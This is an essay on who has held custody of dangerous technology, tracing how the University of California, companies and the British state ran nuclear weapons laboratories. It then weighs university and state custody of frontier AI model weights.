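# Universities, states and companies as custodians of dangerous technology, from nuclear weapons laboratories to frontier AI

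## Who has run weapons laboratories, and what custody means

States design and maintain their nuclear warheads at weapons laboratories. The United States has three. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives; Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. The federal government owns all three but hires outside organizations to run them. For about sixty years the University of California (UC) ran both design laboratories, while companies ran Sandia and the factories that made plutonium and shaped it into weapon parts. The British state ran its weapons laboratory, at Aldermaston, for four decades, handed it to companies in 1993 and took it back in 2021.

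AI has reopened the question of who should hold a dangerous technology. A handful of companies own the most capable models, and some people would rather universities, national laboratories or consortia (several universities, companies or states acting together) held them. The nuclear weapons laboratories offer a long record of how such arrangements work. People can easily misread that record because "control" of a laboratory covers several powers, and the University of California (UC) had few of them over the laboratories it ran.

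### Six powers and two kinds of contract

A custodian is the body that physically holds a dangerous technology and answers for it day to day. Different bodies can hold the six related powers: owning the technology, paying for it, setting its mission, employing the people who work on it, guarding it, and deciding on its use. Official documents can use "custody" more loosely. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*, the annual standard by which the National Nuclear Security Administration rates Livermore's operator, places the laboratory "under the custody of" the Department of Energy (DOE), although the operator manages it. Custody in that sense is close to ownership, and the people who secure the laboratory day to day don't work for DOE.

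Officials call the arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The government defines its needs, funds the work and owns the facilities, and the contractor operates them, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). The contracting agency, called the sponsor, was first the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), later DOE, and since 2000 has been NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency within DOE. NNSA keeps an office at each laboratory to oversee the operator's work. Its *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces the model to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, when the Army Corps of Engineers used such contracts to attract scientists and engineers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the AEC continue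 using them.

The three laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a narrower class. An agency may set one up only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. DOE sponsors 16 of the 41 FFRDCs, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026). All FFRDCs together spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal year 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from NCSES, the government's statistics office for science.

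Under the federal purchasing rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC sees government and supplier data that a normal contractor would not. In return it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. A university, a group of universities, another nonprofit or an industrial company may run one. As Gallo points out, the ban on competing does not apply to the operator's parent organization. This would matter a good deal if the parent sold AI. Contracts last up to five years at a time, but sponsors can renew them repeatedly. Pacific Northwest, a DOE laboratory, has worked under the same contract since 1964. The arrangement appeals to the government largely because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not bind a contractor.

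Not every government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble warheads, and the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee are both GOCO sites, but the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists neither as an FFRDC. Both plants make things to order, and the department does not rely on them for independent advice as it does on Los Alamos.

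### What the University of California held

The federal government owned the land, buildings and equipment at the two weapons laboratories UC ran, as Eklund, a UC lawyer, and Oakley, chair of the faculty's Academic Council, explain in *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (2007). (UC's third laboratory, at Berkeley, stands on the university's own premises and does no secret weapons work.) The government also provided the money. Under the contracts of 2006 and 2007, the operator could draw on the Federal Reserve Bank every day to meet its payroll, so it needed hardly any capital. The government also bore the financial risk of a nuclear accident, and UC would not have taken the job without that protection.

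UC did not set the mission either. When it signed up in 1943, wartime secrecy meant that its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, knew so little about the work that he once speculated in public about a death ray. According to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), a history of UC's part in the weapons laboratories, the government went on to set priorities, programs and budgets, and the university had wide freedom over how to meet them.

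Operators were even further removed from decisions on use. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and in 1948 Harry Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the finished bombs, leaving them with the civilian AEC. Ronald Brady, UC's chief negotiator for the 1992 contracts, said of the university's position, "We don't decide to build nuclear weapons." The director of each laboratory must, however, assess the stockpile every year and certify its condition, which gives one of the operator's employees a formal say on whether the weapons will work, but not on whether to fire them.

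UC's real power was that it employed the laboratory staff, whom DOE could not fire. Even this power had an early exception, when the government chose Los Alamos's first postwar director without consulting UC. The consortia that took over in 2006 and 2007 became the employers of about 18,000 former UC staff, and UC kept the right to nominate the director.

UC and its sponsor, DOE, divided the job of guarding secrets badly. UC had to follow DOE's security directives, but when the FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying in the late 1990s, the bureau forbade the laboratory's director to tell UC's president. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information. Pelfrey judges the division of authority over security "ambiguous at best", which seems fair, because UC could hardly manage a suspected breach that its president wasn't allowed to know about.

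UC therefore held one of the six powers more or less outright and part of another. For decades it also had the right to end its contracts on 12 months' notice, later 18, but it never did so because it regarded the work as a public service. By the time of the consortia that right was gone, while the government could still end the contracts at any time.

### The operators, from 1943 to 2026

Congress passed a law in 2003 that forced UC to compete for the contracts to run its laboratories. UC won the two weapons contracts in partnership with three companies. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) reported that the Los Alamos partnership lost its contract after years of poor ratings, and that a team of UC, Texas A&M University and the nonprofit research organization Battelle won it. The team, called Triad, is also a nonprofit.

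The table adds four sites for comparison. Among them, Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and Rocky Flats, in Colorado, shaped it into warhead cores. Brookhaven, in New York, is a civilian laboratory, but it is a useful comparison because a group of universities ran it for half a century.

| Site | Operator | Type of operator | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California | University | 1943–2006 |
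| | Los Alamos National Security (UC, Bechtel, BWXT, Washington Group) | For-profit consortium | 2006–2018 |
| | Triad (Battelle, Texas A&M, UC) | Nonprofit consortium | 2018– |
| Livermore | University of California | University | 1952–2007 |
| | Lawrence Livermore National Security (now Bechtel, UC, BWXT, Amentum) | For-profit consortium | 2007– |
| Sandia | AT&T | Company | 1949–1993 |
| | Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | Company | 1993–2017 |
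| | Honeywell, through a subsidiary | Company | 2017– |
| Hanford | DuPont | Company | 1943–1946 |
| | General Electric | Company | 1946 to mid-1960s |
| | Various firms; since about 1990 mainly for cleanup | Companies and consortia | Mid-1960s– |
| Rocky Flats | Dow Chemical | Company | 1951–1975 |
| | Rockwell | Company | 1975–1989 |
| | EG&G, then Kaiser-Hill (cleanup and closure) | Companies | 1990–2005 |
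| Brookhaven | Associated Universities | Consortium of universities | 1947–1998 |
| | Brookhaven Science Associates (Battelle, Stony Brook) | Nonprofit consortium | 1998– |
| Aldermaston | Government departments and the UK Atomic Energy Authority | State | 1950–1993 |
| | Hunting-BRAE, then AWE Management | Company consortia | 1993–2021 |
| | AWE, a company that the Ministry of Defence owns | State | 2021– |

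Few of the American contracts are likely to change hands soon. In November 2024 NNSA extended the Livermore contract without a competition, to 30 September 2031 with an option for one more year, according to the University of California. A UC appointee still chairs the consortium's board. At Los Alamos, NNSA exercised all five of Triad's option years at once, extending its contract to October 2028 (NNSA 2022). Honeywell's contract at Sandia ends first, on 30 April 2027.

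Whether the Sandia and Los Alamos contracts are opened to competition depends on a review of whether that would bring a real improvement in cost or performance. NNSA's tentative schedule puts the next competitions in fiscal years 2036 and 2038, which would require extensions approved by the energy secretary. Six of the agency's eight big contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, and it argues that simultaneous competitions exhaust both the supply of good managers and its own staff. Universities also remain secure as managers of civilian laboratories. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the University of Chicago's company will keep running Argonne, near Chicago, for five years from October 2026.

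### Weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

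Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running one copy takes far less, often a single server with a handful of chips.

Private companies hold most of the weights and compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including China's DeepSeek, publish weights for anyone to download, after which the weights have no effective custodian. Google owns much of the compute it uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent a great deal from cloud companies, so their weights are partly stored in other firms' data centers. States own some large machines. In late 2024 Livermore unveiled El Capitan, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, which it runs on government-owned, contractor-operated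 (GOCO) terms. The biggest commercial AI clusters, though, contain several times as many chips.

Unlike UC, an AI company holds all six powers: it owns its weights, pays for them with its investors' and customers' money, chooses what to build, employs the staff, guards the files and decides, within the law, who may use the model and for what. A plan to run AI "like Los Alamos" is therefore incomplete until its backers specify which powers would move, and to whom. A university that took over the staff and left everything else with a government sponsor would be in UC's old position. Owning the weights and deciding on their use would give a university powers that none ever had over the bomb.

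### Designs, plutonium and weights

Warhead designs, plutonium and AI model weights all cost far more to produce than to steal. Rival states are interested in all three, and some insiders need access to them to do their jobs. How far lessons from nuclear weapons laboratories apply to AI depends on how weights differ from warhead designs and plutonium.

| | Warhead design | Kilogram of plutonium | Weights file |
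|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it useful without a factory? | No; a bomb also needs fissile material and precise manufacture | No; one kilogram is too little for a simple bomb, and it needs shaping | Yes, on bought or rented chips |
| Is it commercially valuable? | Hardly; only states want it | Hardly | Extremely |
| Will the owner notice a theft? | Perhaps never | Usually, by weighing what is left | Perhaps never |

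A state that steals a warhead design saves years of trial and error, but it still has to make plutonium or enrich uranium, so the nuclear powers had some margin for leaks. Someone who steals a model's weights faces a smaller obstacle, or none. The nearest equivalent in the old laboratories was probably simulation code of the kind Lee worked on, which drew on decades of expensive tests and could be copied in an afternoon. But that code only helps someone build a weapon, while a copied model can be used immediately.

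The need for compute limits what a thief can do with stolen model weights. A single server can do only so much work at a time, and anyone who wants to run a hundred thousand copies of the model or train a successor needs a data center. Data centers resemble Hanford, which produced plutonium for US nuclear weapons, more closely than weights resemble plutonium, because data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide, while weights can be carried off on a drive. Guarding weights and controlling compute are different jobs and may well suit different custodians.

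Commercial value makes model weights harder to lock away than warhead designs. A weapons laboratory loses no income by keeping a design in a vault, but an AI company earns money by running its weights on many connected machines for the public, so every precaution that slows this down costs it money. Weights don't have to stay secret for as long, because last year's best model may already have free competitors, while a warhead from the 1950s would still destroy a city. But an old model can still be dangerous if it was already able to help someone do serious damage.

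### Four tests for a custodian

Security, the most obvious test of a custodian, means keeping designs, materials and files away from people with no right to them. A clean record is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the most skilled thieves can copy designs or files without leaving a trace. Blame is also hard to assign when powers are divided. In the Lee case, DOE, the FBI and the laboratory all contributed to what went wrong, and a verdict on "university management" has to separate UC's share of the blame from the rest.

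Safety means preventing harm from the work itself to staff, neighbors and land. For AI, it also means preventing harm that a model does while its makers are testing or using it. Much of this depends on safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people report hazards and stop unsafe work. Accident counts alone can mislead, because a site where people report all accidents may look worse than one where they don't report them.

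Openness covers what outsiders can learn and whether scientists can publish, argue with one another and dissent without losing their jobs. It conflicts with security most directly over compartmentalization, which limits each person to the secrets their task requires. A scientist who sees only one component cannot leak the whole design, but also cannot easily spot a mistake in the rest of it.

Resistance to political pressure is the hardest of the four to score. A custodian passes if it can give its sponsor unwelcome advice, or refuse an improper demand, and go on doing its work. But the sponsor answers to an elected government and the custodian usually does not, so a custodian that defied every instruction would be independent but dangerous. Judging a refusal requires knowing what the government asked for and whether the custodian was protecting the public, its scientists or only its contract.

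## The case for universities

David Saxon, a physicist, was president of the University of California from 1975 to 1983, and David Gardner succeeded him and served until 1992. Both often had to explain why a university was running two nuclear weapons laboratories, and Pelfrey records that they gave much the same answer. They said that the US president and Congress decide whether the country needs nuclear weapons, and that if they decide it does, somebody has to run the laboratories. In their view, a university that does so performs a public service, because it protects the scientists' independence and lets them give Washington unbiased advice.

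People who disliked nuclear weapons could still accept the case for having a university run the laboratories. In 1985, James Kane, UC's liaison with the laboratories, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Regents Will Ask Selves* that the weapons would exist for as long as Congress voted for them, and that citizens were better off with a university in charge. Jeremiah Hallisey, one of the Regents who govern UC, asked whether the public would "prefer Union Carbide do it". Less than a year earlier, a gas leak at that company's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

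According to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2017), supporters also believed that many of the best scientists would refuse to work in an ordinary weapons establishment but would join one that felt like a university.

### How the arrangement was supposed to work

Calling the work a public service meant that UC was doing the government a favor and did not have to want the job or compete for it. "One does not compete to perform a public service," a UC official wrote in 1991. When DOE considered putting the 1992 contracts out to bid, Gardner told the energy secretary that UC would not take part, and DOE dropped the idea.

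The payment terms therefore had UC manage the laboratories for "no gain, no loss", so that it would have no profit to protect when it disagreed with its sponsor. UC came close to these terms in practice. In fiscal year 1989 the government paid it $12.25 million on top of the laboratories' own budgets, which came to about $1.9 billion. The university's administrative costs were $2.4 million. California's government took 55% of the remainder to offset what it gave the university, and UC kept the rest for research, buildings and other purposes. These figures come from the UC Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989), a review by professors. The sums were small for such a large operation, but they were growing. Kiernan's *UC Looks for Payoffs from Weapons Labs* reported that the 1987 contract had nearly doubled the fee. The fees after 2006 were much larger.

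UC and DOE used the word "mutuality" for a partnership in which they settled differences by discussion. The contracts referred to "friendly cooperation" and to reaching an understanding before either side acted. But DOE gave the orders on security and safety. It also had to approve the salaries of about 3,500 laboratory employees, and a UC officer complained about the time spent haggling over those salaries.

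Because DOE could not dismiss UC's laboratory staff, a scientist who told Washington that a favored weapon would not work had some protection from retaliation by officials there. He had less protection than a professor, because nobody at the laboratories had tenure. Livermore employees could appeal a dismissal to an independent hearing officer, whose ruling was binding, while at Los Alamos the director made the final decision.

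Peer review was supposed to protect the integrity of the science. UC asked outside scientists to judge the laboratories' programs, so that the sponsor was not the only judge of work it had ordered. Peer review covered individual employees less well, because division directors assessed them rather than committees of fellow scientists.

Together these terms gave the operator few reasons to tell its sponsor what it wanted to hear. But they did nothing about the laboratories' own interest in weapons work, which made up more than three-quarters of their budgets by 1989. Their staff could sincerely overrate that work. William Frazer, the UC vice president responsible for the laboratories, told the professors that the university widened debate there, but conceded that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view". UC could claim only to have reduced the bias in the advice.

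### The absentee landlord

The most damaging criticism came from UC's own faculty. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the Academic Senate, which represents UC's professors, asked for a review of the laboratories. A committee chaired by Paul Zinner, a political scientist, reported in 1970. All but one of its members thought UC's relationship with the laboratories was acceptable in principle, but they wrote that UC behaved like a "benevolent absentee landlord" and that the Regents' role was "largely ornamental". They found this failure to lead more troubling than the weapons. They wanted UC to help shape the laboratories' policies, shift research away from weapons and bring the laboratories closer to the campuses.

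It led to few changes. UC opened up its searches for laboratory directors and set up a scientific advisory committee, but the 1972 contract was much like the old one. In 1978 another committee, under William Gerberding, proposed a board of overseers to examine everything the laboratories did. DOE opposed the board, and UC dropped the proposal. When UC suggested other ways to strengthen its oversight, DOE's head of defense programs, Duane Sewell, replied in 1981 that the operator's job was to carry out its responsibilities, not to expose them to "the crucible of public debate".

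Sewell was defending DOE's authority, but he had identified a problem with the critics' position. Saxon and Gardner's case depended on elected leaders making the decisions about weapons. If the university had steered the laboratories away from weapons, as Zinner's committee wished, it would have made part of that decision itself. Gardner recognized this and said he would accept no arrangement that put UC "into the loop regarding budget and program".

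His position was consistent, but if UC had no say over programs, it was putting its good name behind choices it had not examined. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist and the laboratories' most persistent opponent, argued that UC lent them a "mantle of legitimacy" that helped them sell new weapons to Washington.

In 1989 a committee under Malcolm Jendresen, a professor of dentistry, went further than its predecessors and recommended that UC withdraw. It set five tests for a public service by a university:

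- It should support teaching and research.
- It should fit the university's commitment to free expression.
- The university should do it at least as well as others could.
- It should not seriously harm the university.
- It should contribute to human well-being.

Seven of the eight members concluded that running the laboratories failed these tests when taken together. Six wanted UC to phase out its role, and the other two suggested a separate corporation within the university's legal structure.

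Much of the committee's evidence concerned harm to UC. Gardner's office estimated that he spent two weeks a year on the laboratories, and the senior vice president for academic affairs spent up to a fifth of his time on them. A former student Regent recalled that the committee overseeing the laboratories had met six times during his term, while the full board had held one brief discussion of the quality of undergraduate education. Secrecy also kept most professors and students out. Only about a quarter of the laboratories' spending went to classified work, but 75% of spending at Los Alamos and 55% at Livermore went to work inside secure facilities, where visitors needed an escort.

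These are good reasons for a university to refuse the job, but weaker reasons for a government not to offer it. Whether UC ran the laboratories well matters more to a government. The outside experts the committee interviewed all said that nobody could run them better, though several added that others could do it equally well. The committee agreed that UC was probably as effective as any operator, but called the university's oversight "far from satisfactory". It declined to rule on the effect on human well-being, because that depended on whether nuclear weapons prevent wars or make them more likely.

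### Did UC answer the charge?

Gardner recommended renewing the contracts in 1990 and promised better management. He replaced the small advisory committees with a President's Council on the National Laboratories, whose members came from the faculty, the Regents, government and industry. The 1992 contracts introduced performance measures. UC proposed standards for areas ranging from weapons design to safety procedures, and the council and DOE had to agree to them. The fee came to depend on the results.

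In 1996, the UC Academic Senate's research committee assessed these reforms by applying Jendresen's five tests again. Its *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996) credits UC with significantly improving how it reviewed the laboratories' science. Outside experts visited, and the council graded each scientific division and seldom awarded the top mark. The council's chair, the physicist Sidney Drell, nevertheless warned the Regents to be skeptical of the numerical scores.

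The committee was much less impressed with the rest of UC's management. Apart from the Senate's two leaders, who sat on the council ex officio, only one UC professor had been appointed to it. UC's chief laboratory administrators had come from the laboratories and returned to them afterwards, and 30 to 35 others on its oversight staff had also come from the laboratories. UC still left the directors to define programs and negotiate budgets with DOE. Because DOE paid the legal bills when a laboratory lost an unfair dismissal case, neither the laboratory nor UC had a financial reason to behave better. The committee concluded that, on balance, the arrangement still failed the five tests, and it asked the Senate to let professors vote on whether UC should phase out its role.

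Events at Los Alamos in 2002 supported part of this. A UC team sent to investigate purchasing found lax controls and more than 250 audit recommendations that managers had not acted on. The losses were small. Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that DOE might refuse to cover. But for a decade the President's Council had spent most of its time on science, and no one at UC had made the laboratory deal with the backlog.

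By then it was no longer fair to call UC "absentee." The office that handled the laboratories had grown from one manager and a secretary to more than 20 people, and UC's auditor visited Los Alamos 42 times in one year. UC had answered the charge on scientific quality, where a university has the most to offer, but was late to answer it on business management. It never answered Zinner's complaint that it did not shape the laboratories' policies, because it did not believe it should shape them.

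### What the faculty voted for

UC's professors voted on the laboratories several times, and they changed their minds twice.

| Year | Votes cast | For keeping the laboratories | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3,990 | 57% | 43% |
| 1990 | 4,791 | 36% | 64% |
| 1996 | Fewer than in 2004 | 61% | 39% |
| 2004 | 3,271 | 67% | 21% |

In 1990 professors voted on the Jendresen committee's proposal to leave. The margins ranged from 312–75 at Santa Barbara to 204–201 at Irvine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*. Gardner's aides played down the result because only 42% of professors had taken part; the Senate's research committee later put turnout at 45%. The chair of the Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, reported the result to the Regents as 28% for leaving, 15% against and 57% "other", which gave most of the weight to non-voters.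 The Regents renewed the contracts.

In 1996, after the research committee had asked for a vote on leaving, the Academic Council favored changing UC's management of the laboratories but not ending it, according to Notice's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996). The ballot that followed was a weaker test than the one in 1990, because only six of the nine campuses held it (Blumenthal, *Should We Compete to Manage the DOE Labs?*, 2004) and the question also covered the Berkeley laboratory, which hardly anyone wanted to give up.

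In 2004 the UC Academic Senate sent out more than 12,000 ballots asking whether UC should compete for the two weapons laboratories, now that Congress required competition. About 27% of the faculty replied, and 13% of those took no position. The Senate's *UC Faculty Senate Endorses Competition for National Labs* (2004) calls the support "overwhelming", which is too strong given the low response and that roughly 2,200 professors voted to compete, whereas about 3,100 had voted to leave in 1990. Still, support extended beyond physicists with projects at Livermore. The minutes of the UC Regents' *Committee on Oversight of the Department of Energy Laboratories* (2004) record almost no difference in support between academic fields, between men and women, or between junior and senior professors.

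Supporters mainly cited joint research and the quality of the laboratories' unclassified science, and almost two-thirds also called the work a public service. Among opponents, 80% thought the laboratories' mission was inconsistent with a university's. Only a quarter of respondents thought it appropriate for UC to manage the manufacture of weapon components, which Los Alamos had begun, and about as few wanted to hand business, safety and security to an industrial partner.

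The Academic Council turned these views into conditions for a UC bid in *Academic Council's Statement of Principles On Competing for the NNSA Laboratories* (Blumenthal, 2004). The Council said UC should bid only on a "no cost/no gain" basis, and only if it could run the laboratories better than anyone else. UC should be the dominant partner in any team and keep the right to hire and fire the scientists and key managers. Professors should also help review the laboratories' personnel decisions, as they do on campus. This was probably the fullest written case for university management from anyone at UC, and it described a stronger role than UC had ever played.

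### Universities and AI models

UC officials still defend running weapons laboratories. June Yu, who heads UC's national laboratories office, argued in *Advancing Big Ideas* (2023) that as long as the country relies on nuclear deterrence, it needs people to look after the weapons, and that no one is better suited to this than UC. UC's AI efforts are more modest. The university has put $19 million of its laboratory fees into grants for AI research in genomics, quantum materials, geothermal energy and scientific data, according to IGCC's *UC "AI Science at Scale" Summit Showcases Landmark Innovations* (2026). IGCC is a UC peace and security research institute that the university funded partly to win professors' support for the weapons contracts. The grants pay scientists to use AI and build specialized models, so they do not make UC the custodian of a frontier model.

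Other universities want to build their own general-purpose models. Stanford has signed an agreement with ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, to develop large open-source models, putting society's needs before commercial interests. Digital Watch's *Stanford and Swiss institutes unite on open AI models* describes plans for shared datasets, tests and researcher exchanges. The agreement's backers worry that a few companies will otherwise decide how AI develops and that outsiders will be unable to check their work.

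The Swiss institutes had already shown that public institutions can build such a model. In September 2025, they and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the code and an account of the training data, so anyone can study or adapt the model.

Both projects aim to give models away rather than guard them, so neither is a proposal for custody of dangerous AI. Open release suits a university very well because students can work on the model, researchers can publish everything, and the conflict with secrecy that troubled Jendresen's committee does not arise. But open release works only for models that are safe to publish.

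Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has proposed something closer to custody. In a 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy, he called for a network of publicly funded nonprofit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to research safe AI and defenses against dangerous systems. He preferred several laboratories to one so that no single failure could ruin the effort. He has also argued against publishing the weights of models that people could turn into weapons. The laboratories he proposed would therefore need to keep some of their work secret and guard their most capable models. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025, pursues part of the research agenda, but it is a single laboratory that started with donors' money.

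Like UC's doctrine, Bengio's plan calls for public money, no profit, and scientists who do not work directly for a government. But UC took its mission from Washington and left the decision to build weapons to elected leaders, whereas Bengio's laboratories would exist to make AI safer, and several governments would oversee them.

Companies, rather than elected leaders, decided to build today's frontier models. Saxon and Gardner could tell their critics that the decision to have the bomb was not theirs. A university that took custody of a frontier model could say the same only if a government had first taken over the decision about what to build. Otherwise the university would have to make that decision itself, the role Gardner refused.

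## The case for the state

A government that wants to decide what its scientists build can run the laboratory itself instead of hiring a university. Supporters of this arrangement point to powers that only states have. A state can make laws, compel companies to cooperate, prosecute thieves, and use its intelligence services to find out which foreign agencies are trying to break in. Voters can also dismiss the politicians in charge, but they have no say over who runs a company. Supporters conclude that technology capable of killing people on a large scale belongs under public authority for the same reason that armies do.

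This is an argument for public ownership of the technology and public decisions about its use. Whether the state must also employ the people who do the work is a separate question, and Britain has tried both arrangements.

### Soldiers or civilians?

After the war, Americans argued more about which officials should control atomic energy than about whether officials should control it. The Army helped to draft the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. People who broke its secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of America's wartime science. They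 told Congress that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, accepted the bill with some misgivings, but many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites did not accept it. They had put up with military control during the war and saw no excuse for it in peacetime. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of them considered any nationalization of atomic research a fatal mistake and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation.

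President Truman, who had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, withdrew his support. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. According to Atomic Archive, Groves complained that its security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that it left finished weapons in civilian hands. Congress passed the substitute anyway, and Truman signed it in August 1946. The *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five civilians in charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created a General Advisory Committee and a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could advise the commission.

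The scientists had defeated the Army's bid to control atomic energy, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 still made the government the owner of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. McMahon's first draft had reflected the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists, so many of the people who most feared government control accepted public ownership once civilians were in charge. Supporters of state custody can fairly cite them in favor of public ownership, but not on who should run the laboratories.

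### Aldermaston changes hands

The McMahon Act also ended America's wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, which went on to build its own bomb. The National Archives' *Atomic Weapons Research Establishment and Atomic Weapons Establishment* gives the administrative history. The Ministry of Supply opened a weapons establishment at Aldermaston, a former airfield west of London, in April 1950. Its first director, William Penney, had worked at Los Alamos. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, took over Aldermaston in 1954, followed by the Ministry of Defence in 1973. In 1987 the ministry merged it with two weapons factories to form the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE).

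In December 1989 the defence secretary, Tom King, announced that a contractor would run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). He said that AWE had to produce warheads for the Trident submarines faster from 1992, could not find enough skilled workers in the prosperous Thames Valley, and was short of people who knew how to manage production, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. The opposition agreed that AWE was short of staff but blamed civil service pay. Skilled workers at AWE earned £148 a week when the local average was £209, and vacancies had doubled in two years to 552, according to Hansard's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Bill*.

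Alan Clark, the minister for defence procurement, also argued that industry would do this kind of work in any other field, and that nuclear work needed safeguards rather than civil servants. King denied that this was privatization and cited the University of California's management of Los Alamos as a precedent. The ministry kept the land, the buildings, the sites' police force and the vetting of staff. It also set up a compliance office that could halt any process it thought unsafe. The contractor would not get a business tenant's usual right to stay, so the ministry could replace it.

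In the House of Lords, Lord Williams of Elvel, for Labour, defended the "fundamental principle" that the people who make nuclear weapons should be Crown servants, who answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Lord Mayhew, a Liberal Democrat, thought the ministry's powers would be much weaker than they looked, because no government would want to fight its contractor in court over the safety of warheads. He predicted that ministers would answer questions about delays by saying that they had consulted the contractor. Both men preferred an agency inside government. Labour argued that such an agency could pay competitive wages and recruit outside managers, which would have dealt with most of King's problems without a contractor. Clark replied that only a large company could supply enough experienced managers.

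Mayhew then proposed a compromise in which the state would own most of the shares in the company that ran AWE. The government's spokesman, the Earl of Arran, objected that this would amount to a nationalized company, which would discourage bidders and deprive managers of their freedom. The Lords rejected the amendment by 124 votes to 80 (Hansard, 1991). The consortium Hunting-BRAE took over in 1993, and another, AWE Management, succeeded it in 2000.

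Thirty years after the vote, the government went further than Mayhew had asked. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced in a written statement to Parliament that the ministry would own AWE's operating company outright (Wallace 2020). He conceded that the contractors had brought stability. Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* reported that the change would simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE and make it easier to invest in the warhead program. The Ministry of Defence's *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* (2021) also promised better management and value for money. None of these reasons is an objection in principle to companies making warheads.

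Tom Plant and Matthew Harries wrote in *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, that AWE's big construction projects were late and over budget and that a new contract in 2016 had failed to fix them. But they also blamed the ministry, which had lost so much nuclear expertise that it relied on staff borrowed from AWE. A UK Parliament committee found in 2020 that three projects at nuclear sites, one of them AWE's warhead assembly plant, had together cost £1.35 billion more than planned. The ministry admitted to the committee that it had written poor contracts.

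The staff did not become civil servants again. AWE is still a company that employs its own workforce, holds the nuclear site licenses and works under a contract with the ministry, according to ONR, the nuclear safety regulator. The ministry replaced the shareholders and the board. Aldermaston is therefore only modest evidence for state ownership of the operator. The government had tried both arrangements and chose ownership, but largely because it was tired of managing a difficult contract, and it kept much of the flexibility over staff that contractors had introduced. Aldermaston is better evidence for keeping the physical assets in public hands. Because the ministry had never given up the sites, it could take back the operator almost four years before the contract was due to end.

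Plant and Harries expected public ownership to make AWE more open, since the Freedom of Information Act would now apply to it, but the results are mixed. According to ICO's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2026), a ruling by the regulator that enforces the act, AWE broke the law by failing to answer a request about late payments within 20 working days. A day later, ICO allowed it to withhold the value of a computer company's contract on grounds of national security. NAO, the government's auditor, reported in *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* that the ministry could not produce evidence for £1.5 billion of older AWE projects on its books. These failures show that a public owner can lose track of a secret establishment, but not that AWE is less accountable than it was under contractors, when outsiders had fewer ways of catching such failures.

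### A single government project for AI

Proposals for state custody of AI usually involve one national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could run such a project safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Security is part of the case for a national project. The paper cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights unless the government helps them.

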